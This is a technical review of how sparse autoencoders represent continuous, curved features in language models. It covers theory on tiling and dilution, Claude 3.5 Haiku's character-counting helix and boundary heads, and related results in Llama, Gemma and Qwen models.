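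In another test, Dalili and Mahdavi used SAEs with 256 latents, more than enough to represent a circle, a sphere and a helix placed in 64 dimensions with 5 per cent noise. The ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs (BatchTopK limits the total number of active latents across a batch) all tiled the shapes, with different latents responding to different regions. The TopK and BatchTopK SAEs had four active latents per point, enough to form a basis for any of these shapes, so a shortage of active latents is not the only cause of tiling.

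### Why an L1 penalty rewards extra directions

A second theorem from Dalili and Mahdavi shows that the L1 penalty rewards extra directions even when the existing ones already span the feature's subspace. They consider the risk $R(D)$ of a decoder $D$, which is the average loss when every activation gets the best possible latent values:

$$R(D) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\min_z \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1\right]$$

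Suppose the decoder consists of two perpendicular directions in the plane of a circle. They could reconstruct every point exactly, but the penalty shrinks each coefficient by $\lambda$. The reconstruction of a point at 45 degrees is therefore too small by $\lambda$ along both axes, which leaves a residual of length $1.41\lambda$ along the diagonal. For each unit of activity, a new latent in that direction at first reduces the reconstruction term by $1.41\lambda$ and adds only $\lambda$ to the penalty.

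The same holds in any number of dimensions and for any new direction in the subspace, except a copy or a reversal of a basis vector. If $c$ lists the new direction's coordinates in the basis, the risk falls by at least

$$\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\big(\|c\|_1 - 1\big)^2\,P$$

where $P$ is the probability that a point has the same signs as $c$ wherever $c$ is nonzero and that all its basis coefficients survive the shrinkage. This guarantee is very conservative. For a point at 45 degrees on a circle of radius 1, with $\lambda = 0.1$, it promises a saving of 0.0009, but letting the diagonal latent replace the other two saves 0.036. Dalili and Mahdavi also prove that a basis padded with duplicate latents is not a local minimum, because turning one duplicate slightly towards the diagonal lowers the risk.

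The theorem assumes that the points are spread evenly over a whole sphere of a single radius, and that $\lambda$ is less than $t/\sqrt{d}$. It also assumes the best possible latent values, whereas a real SAE computes its latent values in one pass through its encoder and may not find the best ones. Its loss is therefore at least as high as $R(D)$, and adding a direction may lower $R(D)$ without lowering the loss that training can reach.

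Dalili and Mahdavi restrict this result to L1 and say it does not show that TopK training must fragment a feature. *C²R* (2026) argues that TopK creates a similar incentive for two latents, because replacing them with one combined latent, as happens in absorption, frees one of the k active latents for something else. This argument covers one fixed combination, but a continuous feature has infinitely many, so training an SAE also involves a tradeoff over how many latents to use for them. To address fragmentation, Dalili and Mahdavi propose an SAE that selects whole subspaces.

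### Rare features against finer tilings

An SAE has a limited number of latents, so those that tile a common manifold are unavailable for rarer features. Michaud and colleagues model this as an allocation problem. If feature $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$ and has a loss of $L_i(n_i)$ when it receives $n_i$ latents, the best SAE minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

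The loss splits this way only if each latent helps represent only one feature and the features occupy perpendicular subspaces. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that absorption and overlapping features break these assumptions.

When each feature has only one value, one latent is enough to represent it, so an SAE with $N$ latents learns the $N$ most common features. If the $i$-th most common feature has frequency $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the loss from the features the SAE doesn't learn falls as $N^{-\alpha}$.

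Next, they suppose that every feature is a manifold with a loss of $n^{-\beta}$. A small $\beta$ means that extra latents go on reducing the loss slowly for a long time. The best allocation is then

$$n_i \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$, the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, so that $\gamma$ exceeds 1, latents pile up on the most common manifolds, and the number of features found grows only as

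$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.05$, which are among the rough values the paper discusses, the exponent is 0.62, so an SAE with ten times as many latents finds about four times as many features. The most common feature receives about 45 per cent of all latents. The loss is a poor indicator of this problem because it keeps falling, although by only 11 per cent for each tenfold increase in latents.

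This can happen even when only one feature is a manifold. In a simulation with $\alpha = 0.5$, Michaud and colleagues made the most common feature a manifold and gave each of the others a single value. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million latents used 97 million of them on the manifold and found only 3 million features.

The model comes from *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024), which describes how a neural network divides its capacity among separate clusters of data. In Brill's model, the loss on a cluster falls as $n^{-c/m}$, where $m$ is the cluster's intrinsic dimension and $c$ is at least 2. The circle calculation gives the same form, with a $\beta$ of 2, because the part of the L1 penalty that more latents can remove falls as $1/N^2$. On a sphere of intrinsic dimension $m$, the spacing between evenly spread latents shrinks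 as $n^{-1/m}$, which suggests a $\beta$ of about $2/m$. This extension is an inference rather than a published result. If it is right, runaway tiling is unlikely on smooth curves such as circles, where $\alpha$ would have to exceed 2, and more of a risk on manifolds with many intrinsic dimensions.

Experiments also show that dimension matters. When Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on the surfaces of spheres, the loss on the higher-dimensional spheres kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. For dimensions 6 to 8, the measured $\beta$ was roughly 0.05, well below $2/m$, probably in part because the total loss includes a sparsity penalty that adding latents cannot remove.

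### When the radius varies

These spheres are all hollow, with every point at the same distance from the origin. In a language model, a feature can also vary in intensity, and Engels and colleagues saw this in the radius of the weekday circle. Michaud and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with points whose distance from the origin ranged from 0.5 to 2. This time the loss levelled off once the SAE had about $2d$ latents, where $d$ is the dimension of the subspace. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and JumpReLU SAEs with a different sparsity penalty gave the same result.

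Michaud and colleagues think these SAEs learned a basis, with one latent for each direction along each axis. For a circle, this is the four-latent solution. If real features vary in radius like this, SAEs would not keep devoting more latents to a manifold without limit. Michaud and colleagues consider this probably the strongest argument against runaway tiling.

This result is compatible with the L1 theorem. If every activation had ideal latent values, a decoder with more directions would still be better when the radius varies, because an extra direction never raises the best achievable loss at any radius and lowers it wherever the radius exceeds $\lambda\sqrt{d}$. The most likely obstacle is the encoder. The argument that follows rests on known properties of ReLU latents, but neither paper makes it.

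### What a linear encoder can select

A ReLU latent fires only for inputs beyond a flat boundary, and its threshold sets the boundary's position. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that the other latents don't affect this boundary.

On a circle of radius 1, such a boundary cuts off an arc, and a higher threshold gives a shorter arc. If 24 latents are evenly spaced around the circle and each fires as far as its neighbours' directions, the threshold is $\cos 15° = 0.966$. With the same threshold at radius 2, each latent fires within 61 degrees of its own direction, so about eight fire at once. At radius 0.95, none fires. A flat boundary covers the same range of angles at every radius only if it passes through the origin, and that range is then 180 degrees.

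Adding more latents of this kind saves nothing. With zero thresholds, reconstructing both $x$ and $-x$ exactly requires

$$\sum_i (w_i \cdot x)\,d_i = 2x$$

for every $x$ in the plane, where $w_i$ is a latent's encoder vector and $d_i$ its unit decoder direction. It follows that the dot products $w_i \cdot d_i$ add up to 4, so the lengths of the encoder vectors add up to at least 4. Each unit of length adds $1/\pi$ to the average L1 cost on a circle of radius 1. The cost is therefore at least $4/\pi$, or 1.27, which four latents already achieve. In $d$ dimensions, the same argument shows that $2d$ latents reach the minimum.

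This matches the plateau that Michaud and colleagues observed, but it doesn't prove that every trained SAE must plateau there, because a real SAE can have other thresholds and some error. An SAE could still use many latents on a manifold whose radius barely varies, though finer tilings need a steadier radius. With the thresholds above, all 24 latents turn off if the radius drops by 3.4 per cent. With eight latents and thresholds set in the same way, each latent stays active at the centre of its arc until the radius has dropped by 29 per cent.

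Hindupur and colleagues found a related failure in SAEs trained on two-dimensional clusters at different distances from the origin. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents identified an outer cluster perfectly, but their F1 scores for an inner cluster never exceeded 0.5. Any half-space that contained the inner cluster also included points from other clusters.

The argument does not apply to TopK SAEs. If the encoder has no biases, doubling the length of an activation doubles every latent's score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the same latents fire at every radius. A TopK SAE could therefore tile a circle of varying radius, but Michaud and colleagues did not test this.

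More general work also finds limits in one-pass encoders. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity cannot recover every sparse code when the activation has fewer entries than the code, though it may still recover most of them. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) kept the decoders of trained SAEs and replaced their encoders with an iterative solver, but the results were still worse than with a decoder learned using the solver. A weak encoder may therefore do lasting harm by affecting which directions the decoder learns during training. That would fit the results on artificial spheres, where SAEs learned a basis even though more directions would have worked better with ideal latent values.

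### Signs of tiling in trained SAEs

Fine tiling would produce closely spaced decoder directions. Michaud and colleagues looked for these in Gemma Scope SAEs from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The decoder directions were more similar to each other than random directions would be, but few latents had an almost identical neighbour. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. They examined these latents in one SAE with about 262,000 latents, and in every case the neighbour was dead, meaning it never fired in over 250 million tokens.

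Many of the live latents in these pairs fired on single digits or single letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the SAE had begun to tile a manifold, and latents that came too close together then died during training. They found many more near-duplicates in an SAE they trained with an L1 penalty on Inception-v1, an image classifier. These could be plain copies, however, because the L1 penalty is the same whether one latent represents a feature or two identical latents split its activation.

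The search in Gemma Scope is good evidence against very fine tiling of circles, but it would miss coarser tilings, such as eight latents around a circle, where neighbours have a similarity of only 0.71. It would also miss tilings with many more latents in higher dimensions. Ten thousand directions spread evenly over a sphere in seven dimensions have nearest neighbours with a similarity of roughly 0.9, well below the level that Michaud and colleagues examined. In their own experiments, spheres of about this dimension absorbed latents most readily.

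Dalili and Mahdavi looked for redundancy in whole clusters of decoder directions, using the SAEs from Engels and colleagues' circle search. They divided the number of latents in each cluster by the number of principal components needed to explain 80 per cent of its variance. The median ratio was 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral 7B. They take this as a sign that several latents share a low-dimensional structure, but the evidence is weak, because a cluster of equally separated directions with no such structure would have a ratio of about 1.3, while a circle tiled by 24 latents would have a ratio of 12. Bhalla and colleagues found clearer redundancy, which they call dilution, for particular concepts in Llama 3.1 8B.

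### The unknown values of α and β

Whether real SAEs waste latents on the scale of the simulation depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and nobody has measured either reliably. To estimate $\alpha$, Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fire. Frequency fell with rank at slopes of -0.57 and -0.74, so they suggest $\alpha$ is roughly 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent matches one feature.

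That conversion seems mistaken. In their model, frequency falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so a slope of -0.74 would give an $\alpha$ of about -0.26, and latents would not pile up for any positive $\beta$. But the slopes may be weak evidence about features anyway, because if many latents tile a manifold that occurs often, each fires on only a fraction of its occurrences, which flattens the curve. Michaud and colleagues themselves warn that tiling and absorption could distort the estimate.

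They also offer a more speculative estimate of $\alpha$ from the rate at which language models improve with size, assuming that larger models improve by learning rarer features. Published rates would put $\alpha$ at 0.07 or 0.34. With $\beta$ at 0.05, both values still fall in the harmful regime, but the harm is much smaller at 0.07, where ten times as many latents would find 9.6 times as many features, than at 0.34, where they would find 6.1 times as many.

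The value of $\beta$ depends on the shapes of real features and on how much their radius varies. Michaud and colleagues are also unsure what an SAE would do with a curve that ripples through many extra dimensions, as Olah suspects real ones do. Some evidence comes from *The Geometric Wall* (2026), which fitted scaling laws to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs and found that the geometry of a layer's activations predicts how quickly error falls as latents are added. In the allocation model, $\beta$ sets how fast the loss falls when latents pile up on manifolds, and $\alpha$ sets it when they do not, so one would expect a link with geometry in the harmful regime. However, $\alpha$ could also differ between layers, and one cannot infer the $\beta$ of any single manifold from the rate for a whole layer.

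## How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters in a line

The weekday circle has only seven values, and positions between them seem to mean little to the model. A running character count is closer to continuous, because it has many values and neighbouring ones are nearly interchangeable. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied such a count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic, in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They found latents that tile a curve, and in this case the latents led them to the curve and to the mechanism that uses it.

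### The line-breaking task

Source code, emails and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where such a line ends, a model has to count the characters so far, infer the width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. The input doesn't include any of these quantities, because tokens aren't labelled with their lengths.

Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and added new ones at the last word boundary within $k$ characters, with $k$ ranging from 15 to 150. At every width, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line. Their main example has 50-character lines. The last line has reached 42 characters, and the next word, "aluminum", would take ten more, including its space and full stop. It doesn't fit, so the model should predict a newline. In a second version of the passage, the next word is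 "tin", which fits.

The analysis began with an attribution graph, which shows how latents excite or inhibit one another on a particular prompt. The latents came from a 10-million-latent crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. In the graph, latents for the current position and for the width of the previous line activate latents for being close to the line's limit. These and a latent for the planned word "aluminum" together activate a latent that predicts a newline.

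### Ten latents along a curve

Two of the position latents were active on the last word before the break. One seemed to fire when the character count was between 35 and 55, and the other when it was between 45 and 65. To find the rest, Gurnee and colleagues averaged every latent's activation at each character count, and found ten with smooth profiles that varied strongly with the count. Each latent covers a limited range, and the ranges widen as the count grows. For most counts, two latents are active.

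The overlap suggested that the latents were approximating a continuous curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components captured 95 per cent of the variance. The averages look like a helix in the first three components and twist in a more complex way in the next three. The curve's intrinsic dimension is therefore 1 and its ambient dimension about 6. The 95 per cent refers to the averages. Single tokens are noisier, and classifiers trained to read the count after layer 1 were typically off by about five characters.

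When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the activations from the ten latents alone, they got almost the same curve, with slight kinks near each latent's direction. Two or three neighbouring latents are active at a time, and their relative strengths give the position between them.

A linear regression on the activations after layer 1 predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but this doesn't by itself show that the count is represented along a single direction. A curve can advance steadily along one direction while it winds through several others, and the regression detects only the steady advance.

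Michaud and colleagues worry that an SAE might keep adding latents to a manifold without limit. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that this does not happen here, because crosscoders of three different sizes learned count latents with very similar ranges. They suggest that the start of the line anchors the pattern. The crosscoder result fits the earlier inference that an SAE is unlikely to keep adding latents to a smooth curve indefinitely. They did find some feature splitting. Three latents covered roughly the same counts, but one fired at all line widths, one responded more to wide lines and one responded more to positions close to the limit.

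### Why the curve ripples

If the model stored the count along one direction, it would have to make the vector for 150 far longer than the vector for 1 to keep 150 values distinguishable, and its normalisation steps would remove much of that difference. It could instead give every count its own perpendicular direction, but that would take 150 dimensions. Arranging the counts around a circle would take only two, but neighbouring counts would be just 2.4 degrees apart.

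A rippled curve is a compromise. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate it with points on a circle, each of which should be similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to everything else. That pattern is easy to achieve in 150 dimensions. They then find the best approximation in five. If all five dimensions have equal weight, the curve is

$$v(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}\big(1,\ \sqrt2\cos\theta,\ \sqrt2\sin\theta,\ \sqrt2\cos2\theta,\ \sqrt2\sin2\theta\big)$$

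and the similarity of two points separated by an angle $\Delta$ is

$$v(\theta)\cdot v(\theta+\Delta) = \frac{1+2\cos\Delta+2\cos2\Delta}{5}$$

Every point has length 1, as on a circle of radius 1, but close neighbours are 1.41 times as far apart because the $2\theta$ terms go round twice. This arrangement also creates some unwanted similarity between distant points. As $\Delta$ grows, the similarity falls to zero at 72 degrees and to -0.25 at about 104 degrees, then climbs back to 0.2 on the opposite side. Gurnee and colleagues call this rebound "ringing" and found it in the average activations, in their probes and in the decoder directions of the ten latents.

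This supports the suspicion of Olah, one of the paper's authors, that networks use extra dimensions to keep neighbouring values apart. Gurnee and colleagues call the rippled shape optimal, but the proof covers only the toy problem, where the desired similarities are known in advance. It doesn't show that training produced Haiku's curve for this reason. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) instead derive similar wave-like shapes from the training data. They prove that if the statistics of which words occur together have a symmetry, as they might for the months, the word embeddings inherit it. The two explanations are compatible, although the theorem is about words, and a character count is something the model computes.

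### How attention heads build and compare the counts

Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each earlier token, and attends most to the tokens whose keys have the largest dot product with the query.

Several heads in the first two layers build the count together. One of them attends to the last newline for about the first four tokens of a line, and meanwhile writes a count of 5 to 20 characters. Once it no longer attends to the newline, it writes a count of about 40, adjusted down or up depending on whether the recent tokens are short or long. Other heads do the same with different starting points. Each first-layer head's output lies nearly on a straight ray, and the curve appears only when the heads' outputs are added. Five first-layer heads predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93,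 and eleven heads across both layers reach 0.97.

Newline tokens carry a similar curve for the width of the line they end. The model detects that a line is nearly full by comparing the two curves, using attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads. In the activations, the probe directions for a count and for the same line width have a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. After a boundary head's query and key matrices transformed these directions, Gurnee and colleagues found a maximum similarity of almost 1, and each count lined up with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the newline when the line is almost full, whatever its width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such structure.

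The toy curve shows why one matrix can do this for every count. Moving each point along the curve by an angle $\varphi$ is a rotation that turns the first pair of wave coordinates by $\varphi$ and the second by $2\varphi$. Most rippled curves don't have this property. If the count were one-dimensional, the comparison would fail, because the dot product would just multiply count by width and rise steadily without peaking near the end of the line.

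The model uses sets of about three boundary heads with different offsets to represent how many characters are left in the line, because a single head's output is about the same with 5 left as with 17. Each head's output is almost one-dimensional, but the sum of the outputs traces a two-dimensional curve that separates all the possible counts.

Near the end of the network, Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next token in almost perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary can then separate the cases where the token fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary scored an AUC of 0.91, meaning it has a 91% chance of ranking a random line break above a random position without one.

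### Testing the mechanism

Gurnee and colleagues first deleted the count subspace at one early layer. Compared with deleting a random subspace of the same size, this made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a newline.

Next, they changed the count in the "aluminum" example. They subtracted the average activation for the original count and added the average for a new count $c$:

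$$a_{\text{patched}} = a - \mu_{\text{original}} + \mu_c$$

They made this edit on the last two tokens at three early layers. The edit still changed whether the model broke the line when it was restricted to the six-dimensional subspace. A similar edit in the two-dimensional subspace for the number of characters remaining in the line also controlled the newline prediction.

These edits use averages for labelled counts, so they test the curve directly. They also test the ten latents indirectly, because these reproduce almost the same curve. A deletion can also remove unrelated information stored in the same directions, but Gurnee and colleagues think this is less of a problem here because the count is active on nearly every token, which leaves less room for other features to share its directions.

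Gurnee and colleagues also used the mechanism to predict a failure. Some of the counting heads normally attend from one newline to the previous one, but in records of code changes they attend to the marker "@@" instead. When they inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" passage without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it and the newline prediction was disrupted. They then tried 180 two-character insertions. Most lowered the newline's probability moderately from 0.79 and usually left it as the top prediction. The few that lowered it sharply were mostly code symbols or delimiters, and many of these also drew the heads' attention away. This is good evidence for the account, because the weakness would be hard to guess without it.

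### The latent account and the geometric account

Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two descriptions of one object. One can state the count as a list of active latents with their strengths, or as a position on the curve. The list of latents involves more to keep track of. It describes a boundary head as a table of interactions, such as the one between "the previous line was 40 to 60 characters long" and "the current count is 35 to 50". With ten latents for each quantity, the table would have a hundred entries. Described geometrically, the head rotates one curve against another by a fixed offset.

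The latent account is true but more complicated than it needs to be, which the researchers call a "complexity tax". The geometric account also helped them predict what they would find next. After finding one boundary head, they correctly predicted that there must be others, because one head could not produce the necessary curvature.

The latents were better for discovery. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand the task with probes and patching alone, and made little progress. They didn't know that the model treats line width and character count as separate quantities, or that it stores the width only on newline tokens, and they were looking for one-dimensional representations. The latents showed which quantities the model uses and where. They were also the only description available for steps such as planning the next word, where nobody knows what curve to look for.

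This is the best case for tiling so far. A latent that fires between 35 and 55 characters into a line is a good clue to the underlying variable. A neat basis for the six-dimensional subspace might have been less helpful, because some of its latents would probably rise and fall several times along the line.

Much of the work was still manual. Dozens of latents were related to newlines, and the researchers could not tell how they differed by reading the text that activated them. The latents' roles became clear only on synthetic text with known counts. The researchers also had to choose the variable, collect the ten latents, average activations by label, and work out what the relevant heads did to the curves. They describe the result as "an existence proof more than a general recipe" and call for methods that find such structures without supervision. Bhalla and colleagues call assembling geometry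 from directions afterwards "a workaround, not a solution".

### Counting curves in other models

Haiku's weights are not public, and its latents came from a crosscoder, so it matters whether ordinary SAEs on open models show the same structure. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested several model families on web text wrapped at 150 characters. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B all had ordered curves, usually in about three dimensions and in later layers than in Haiku. GPT-2's curve was much weaker, and its largest version predicted 19.7 per cent of line breaks, compared with 63.8 per cent for the much smaller Pythia-410M.

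Public SAEs for Llama and Gemma contained latents that each peaked at a particular range of counts. Projecting the average activations onto the span of these latents' decoder directions preserved the curve almost perfectly. This test is weaker than the one on Haiku because it shows only that the span contains the curve, not that the latents' actual values reproduce it. Every line also had the same width, so the curve could equally represent the number of characters remaining. T-Tech found that automatically generated descriptions of the latents often missed their role in counting.

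Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, confirmed that Llama 3.1 8B uses its helix by deleting the helix's three main dimensions at layer 5, which sharply increased the model's line-breaking errors. They then fine-tuned the model to bring the helix closer to an ideal shape, without training it on line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary fine-tuning. But when they copied only the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. The fine-tuning must have changed something else that matters, so the helix is probably only part of what limits the model's accuracy.

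Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found the same comparison mechanism in Llama 3.1 70B, where three heads in layer 18 compare the current position with a target length. The two quantities lie on aligned curves with the same ringing as in Haiku. The heads are active near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells, as well as in sentences with a requested number of words.

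The pattern does not extend to every ordered quantity. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, examined bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B. SAE latents tiled bracket depth most cleanly, but in the example they plotted, the average activations for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, so the latents may not separate those depths well. Many latents were selective for the size of numbers, but their responses were erratic and formed no orderly family, so an investigator starting from them would have had no curve to follow.

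## Continuous concepts in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues studied how SAEs represent nine concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, including temperature, colour, age and years, and found that many partly redundant latents share each concept. The ten character-count latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku divide their curve more cleanly, with two or three active at each position. Bhalla and colleagues also argue, on much weaker evidence, that curved concepts explain two common complaints about SAEs, that retraining one produces different latents and that steering with single latents works poorly.

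### Adding up points on curves

Bhalla and colleagues model an activation as an additive mixture of manifolds:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i + \epsilon, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_i$ is the manifold for concept $i$, $m_i$ is one point on it, $S$ is the small set of concepts present, and $\epsilon$ is noise. A sentence about a hot Tuesday would contribute one point on the temperature curve and another on the weekday circle. This is the multidimensional sum that Engels and colleagues proposed, with each term restricted to a curve or surface inside its subspace.

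Each activation adds several concepts together, which makes the shape of any one concept hard to find. Classical manifold learning assumes that each data point lies on one manifold, so a point's neighbours show the local shape. Here, an activation's neighbours share a whole combination of concepts. Dictionaries whose entries are landmarks (typical activations) instead of directions have the same problem. Bhalla and colleagues prove that landmarks covering a combination of two manifolds stay at a distance from each separate manifold. If 24 landmarks cover one circle, covering every combination of two circles equally finely takes 576. An SAE that adds directions needs only 24 latents per circle, or 48 in total.

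### When a fixed group of latents is enough

Bhalla and colleagues define subspace capture as follows, after subtracting the manifold's fixed offset from the origin. An SAE captures $\mathcal{M}$ at precision $\varepsilon$ if there is a group $G$, with as many latents as the manifold has ambient dimensions, such that

$$\Big\| m - \sum_{i \in G} z_i(m)\, d_i \Big\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } m \in \mathcal{M}$$

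They prove that an SAE captures a manifold of ambient dimension $k$ under three conditions. The dictionary must contain $k$ latents whose directions span exactly the manifold's subspace. Every pair of directions in the dictionary must be nearly perpendicular, with an absolute cosine similarity below $1/(2k-1)$. The reconstruction error must be small everywhere on the manifold, and the SAE then captures the manifold to within a tolerance proportional to that error. When directions are this close to perpendicular, a point in the subspace has only one sparse description, so latents other than those $k$ can contribute very little.

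The theorem's result depends mostly on its conditions. For a circle, the limit on similarity is 1/3, but among any three directions in a plane, at least two have an absolute similarity of at least 0.5. The theorem therefore assumes that the plane contains only two latents, which rules out tiling in advance. It also allows negative latent values. A ReLU SAE needs opposite pairs of latents to cover a circle centred on the origin, and these pairs break the limit because their similarity is -1. Trained SAEs don't meet the condition either. In Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues found the weekday latents by linking directions with similarities above 0.5.

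The proof also replaces the SAE's encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, a procedure that picks latents one at a time and refits their values after each choice. The theorem therefore shows when an SAE with a good basis would use it, but not when training would find such a basis.

When capture fails, Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of tiling by how much the sets of active latents overlap. In shattering, the sets are nearly disjoint, so activity passes from one latent to the next along the manifold. In dilution, several latents fire at each point, their combination changes gradually, and many latents cover the same region. No group of latents as small as the ambient dimension accounts for the manifold.

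### Forty-eight artificial manifolds

To see when each arrangement occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built activations from known shapes. They used eight types of manifold: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six variants of each and placed the resulting 48 manifolds in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space. Each test activation was the sum of one point from each of four manifolds, plus a small amount of noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million such sums, allowing between 3 and 25 active latents.

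Their main measure is restricted $R^2$. For each manifold, they select the latent whose decoder direction explains the most variance, then the one that explains the most of what remains, and so on up to $n$ latents. They keep only those latents' values and compare the partial reconstruction $\hat{m}^{(n)}$ with the true contribution:

$$R^2(n) = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \|m_j - \hat{m}_j^{(n)}\|^2}{\sum_j \|m_j - \bar{m}\|^2}$$

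Here $\bar{m}$ is the manifold's average point. A score near 1 when $n$ equals the ambient dimension indicates capture.

The SAEs captured the manifolds best with about four active latents. They tiled the manifolds when too few latents were active and diluted them when too many were. Only one tested setting, three active latents, was below the optimum.

An optimum of four active latents is surprising because four latents cannot span all the manifolds in an activation. The eight types have an average ambient dimension of about 2.6, so the four manifolds in an activation have about 10.5 dimensions between them. When Bhalla and colleagues looked at which latents fire together, the groups were clearest with 8 to 16 active latents, which is more consistent with that total.

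The test also leaves out variation in radius. In Michaud and colleagues' experiments, this variation stopped SAEs from adding ever more latents. Bhalla and colleagues rescaled every manifold to the same average size, so the six circles and six spheres, which began with different radii, all had a radius of 1.

### Dilution at layer 19

Bhalla and colleagues collected Llama's layer-19 activations at the last token of prompts such as "They are 40 years old", changing the age, temperature, year or colour code each time. They trained five SAE designs on 500 million tokens of general text: ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, which trains nested groups of latents of increasing size. Each SAE had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, which is 8 or 16 times the dimension of the activation. They aimed for an L0 of 64, 128 or 256 in every design except the L1 one, where the penalty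 sets the sparsity.

They analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. Of the 25 SAEs they list, 16 met this threshold, and all but one of these left between 11 and 15 per cent unexplained. These SAEs are a fair sample of current practice, but their errors are well above the small error that the theorem requires.

Restricted $R^2$ rose as Bhalla and colleagues included more latents, and it levelled off only when the number of latents was well above each manifold's ambient dimension. They conclude that the SAEs dilute these manifolds. The ambient dimension is a slightly strict threshold, since latents cannot be negative and two may be needed per dimension. But they describe diluted groups as often ten times larger than the ambient dimension, and non-negativity would explain only a factor of two. The published curve averages over manifolds and SAE designs, so we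 can't tell from it whether some concept or design comes close to capture.

Individual latents are often easy to interpret. In the temperature example from Goodfire's plain-language account of the work, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, one latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end of the curve, and another for extreme heat fires at the other. Both labels are accurate, but a reader couldn't tell from either one that the latent is part of a scale.

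To study how SAEs represent years, Bhalla and colleagues plotted the values of each SAE's ten leading latents against the year. The resulting tuning curves were smooth and overlapped, like those for the character count. However, most SAEs also had some latents that fired on years with the same last digit and others that fired on particular decades.

This may be partly due to Llama's tokenizer, which splits a four-digit year into its first three digits and its last, so 1987 becomes "198" and "7". A latent for years ending in 7 could be detecting the current token, and a latent for the 1980s could be detecting the previous one. Digit and decade latents would also form an efficient code, because about 30 of them could identify each of the 199 years in the test. "Tiling" is a somewhat loose term for this, since a latent that fires every ten years doesn't cover one continuous period.

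They sampled points throughout the three-dimensional space around the weekday circle and recorded which latent responded most strongly to each. Every design divided the space into regions for different days, but TopK regions depended on angle, while L1 regions had flat boundaries, as Hindupur and colleagues' analysis of encoders would predict.

### Grouping latents by when they fire

If many latents share a manifold, an interpreter has to identify which ones do. Bhalla and colleagues do this from the latents' firing patterns. Counting how often two latents fire together can mislead, because a latent that is active on most tokens often fires with unrelated latents. Two latents may also fire together only because both tend to fire with a third, such as one for the topic of the text.

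Their method begins by reducing each latent to a switch, with $s_i = 1$ if latent $i$ fires and $s_i = -1$ if it doesn't. They then fit a pairwise Ising model, a tool from the physics of magnets, to the patterns of switches:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The term $h_i$ absorbs how often latent $i$ fires overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between two latents when the states of all the others are fixed. It follows from the formula that the odds of latent $i$ firing, given the rest, are

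$$\frac{P(s_i = 1 \mid \text{rest})}{P(s_i = -1 \mid \text{rest})} = \exp\Big(2h_i + 2\sum_{j \ne i} J_{ij}\, s_j\Big)$$

Switching latent $j$ on therefore multiplies the odds that latent $i$ fires by $e^{4J_{ij}}$. A coupling of 0.5 multiplies these odds by about seven, and a coupling of -0.5 divides them by about seven. If the coupling is zero, latent $j$ doesn't change the odds once the other latents are known.

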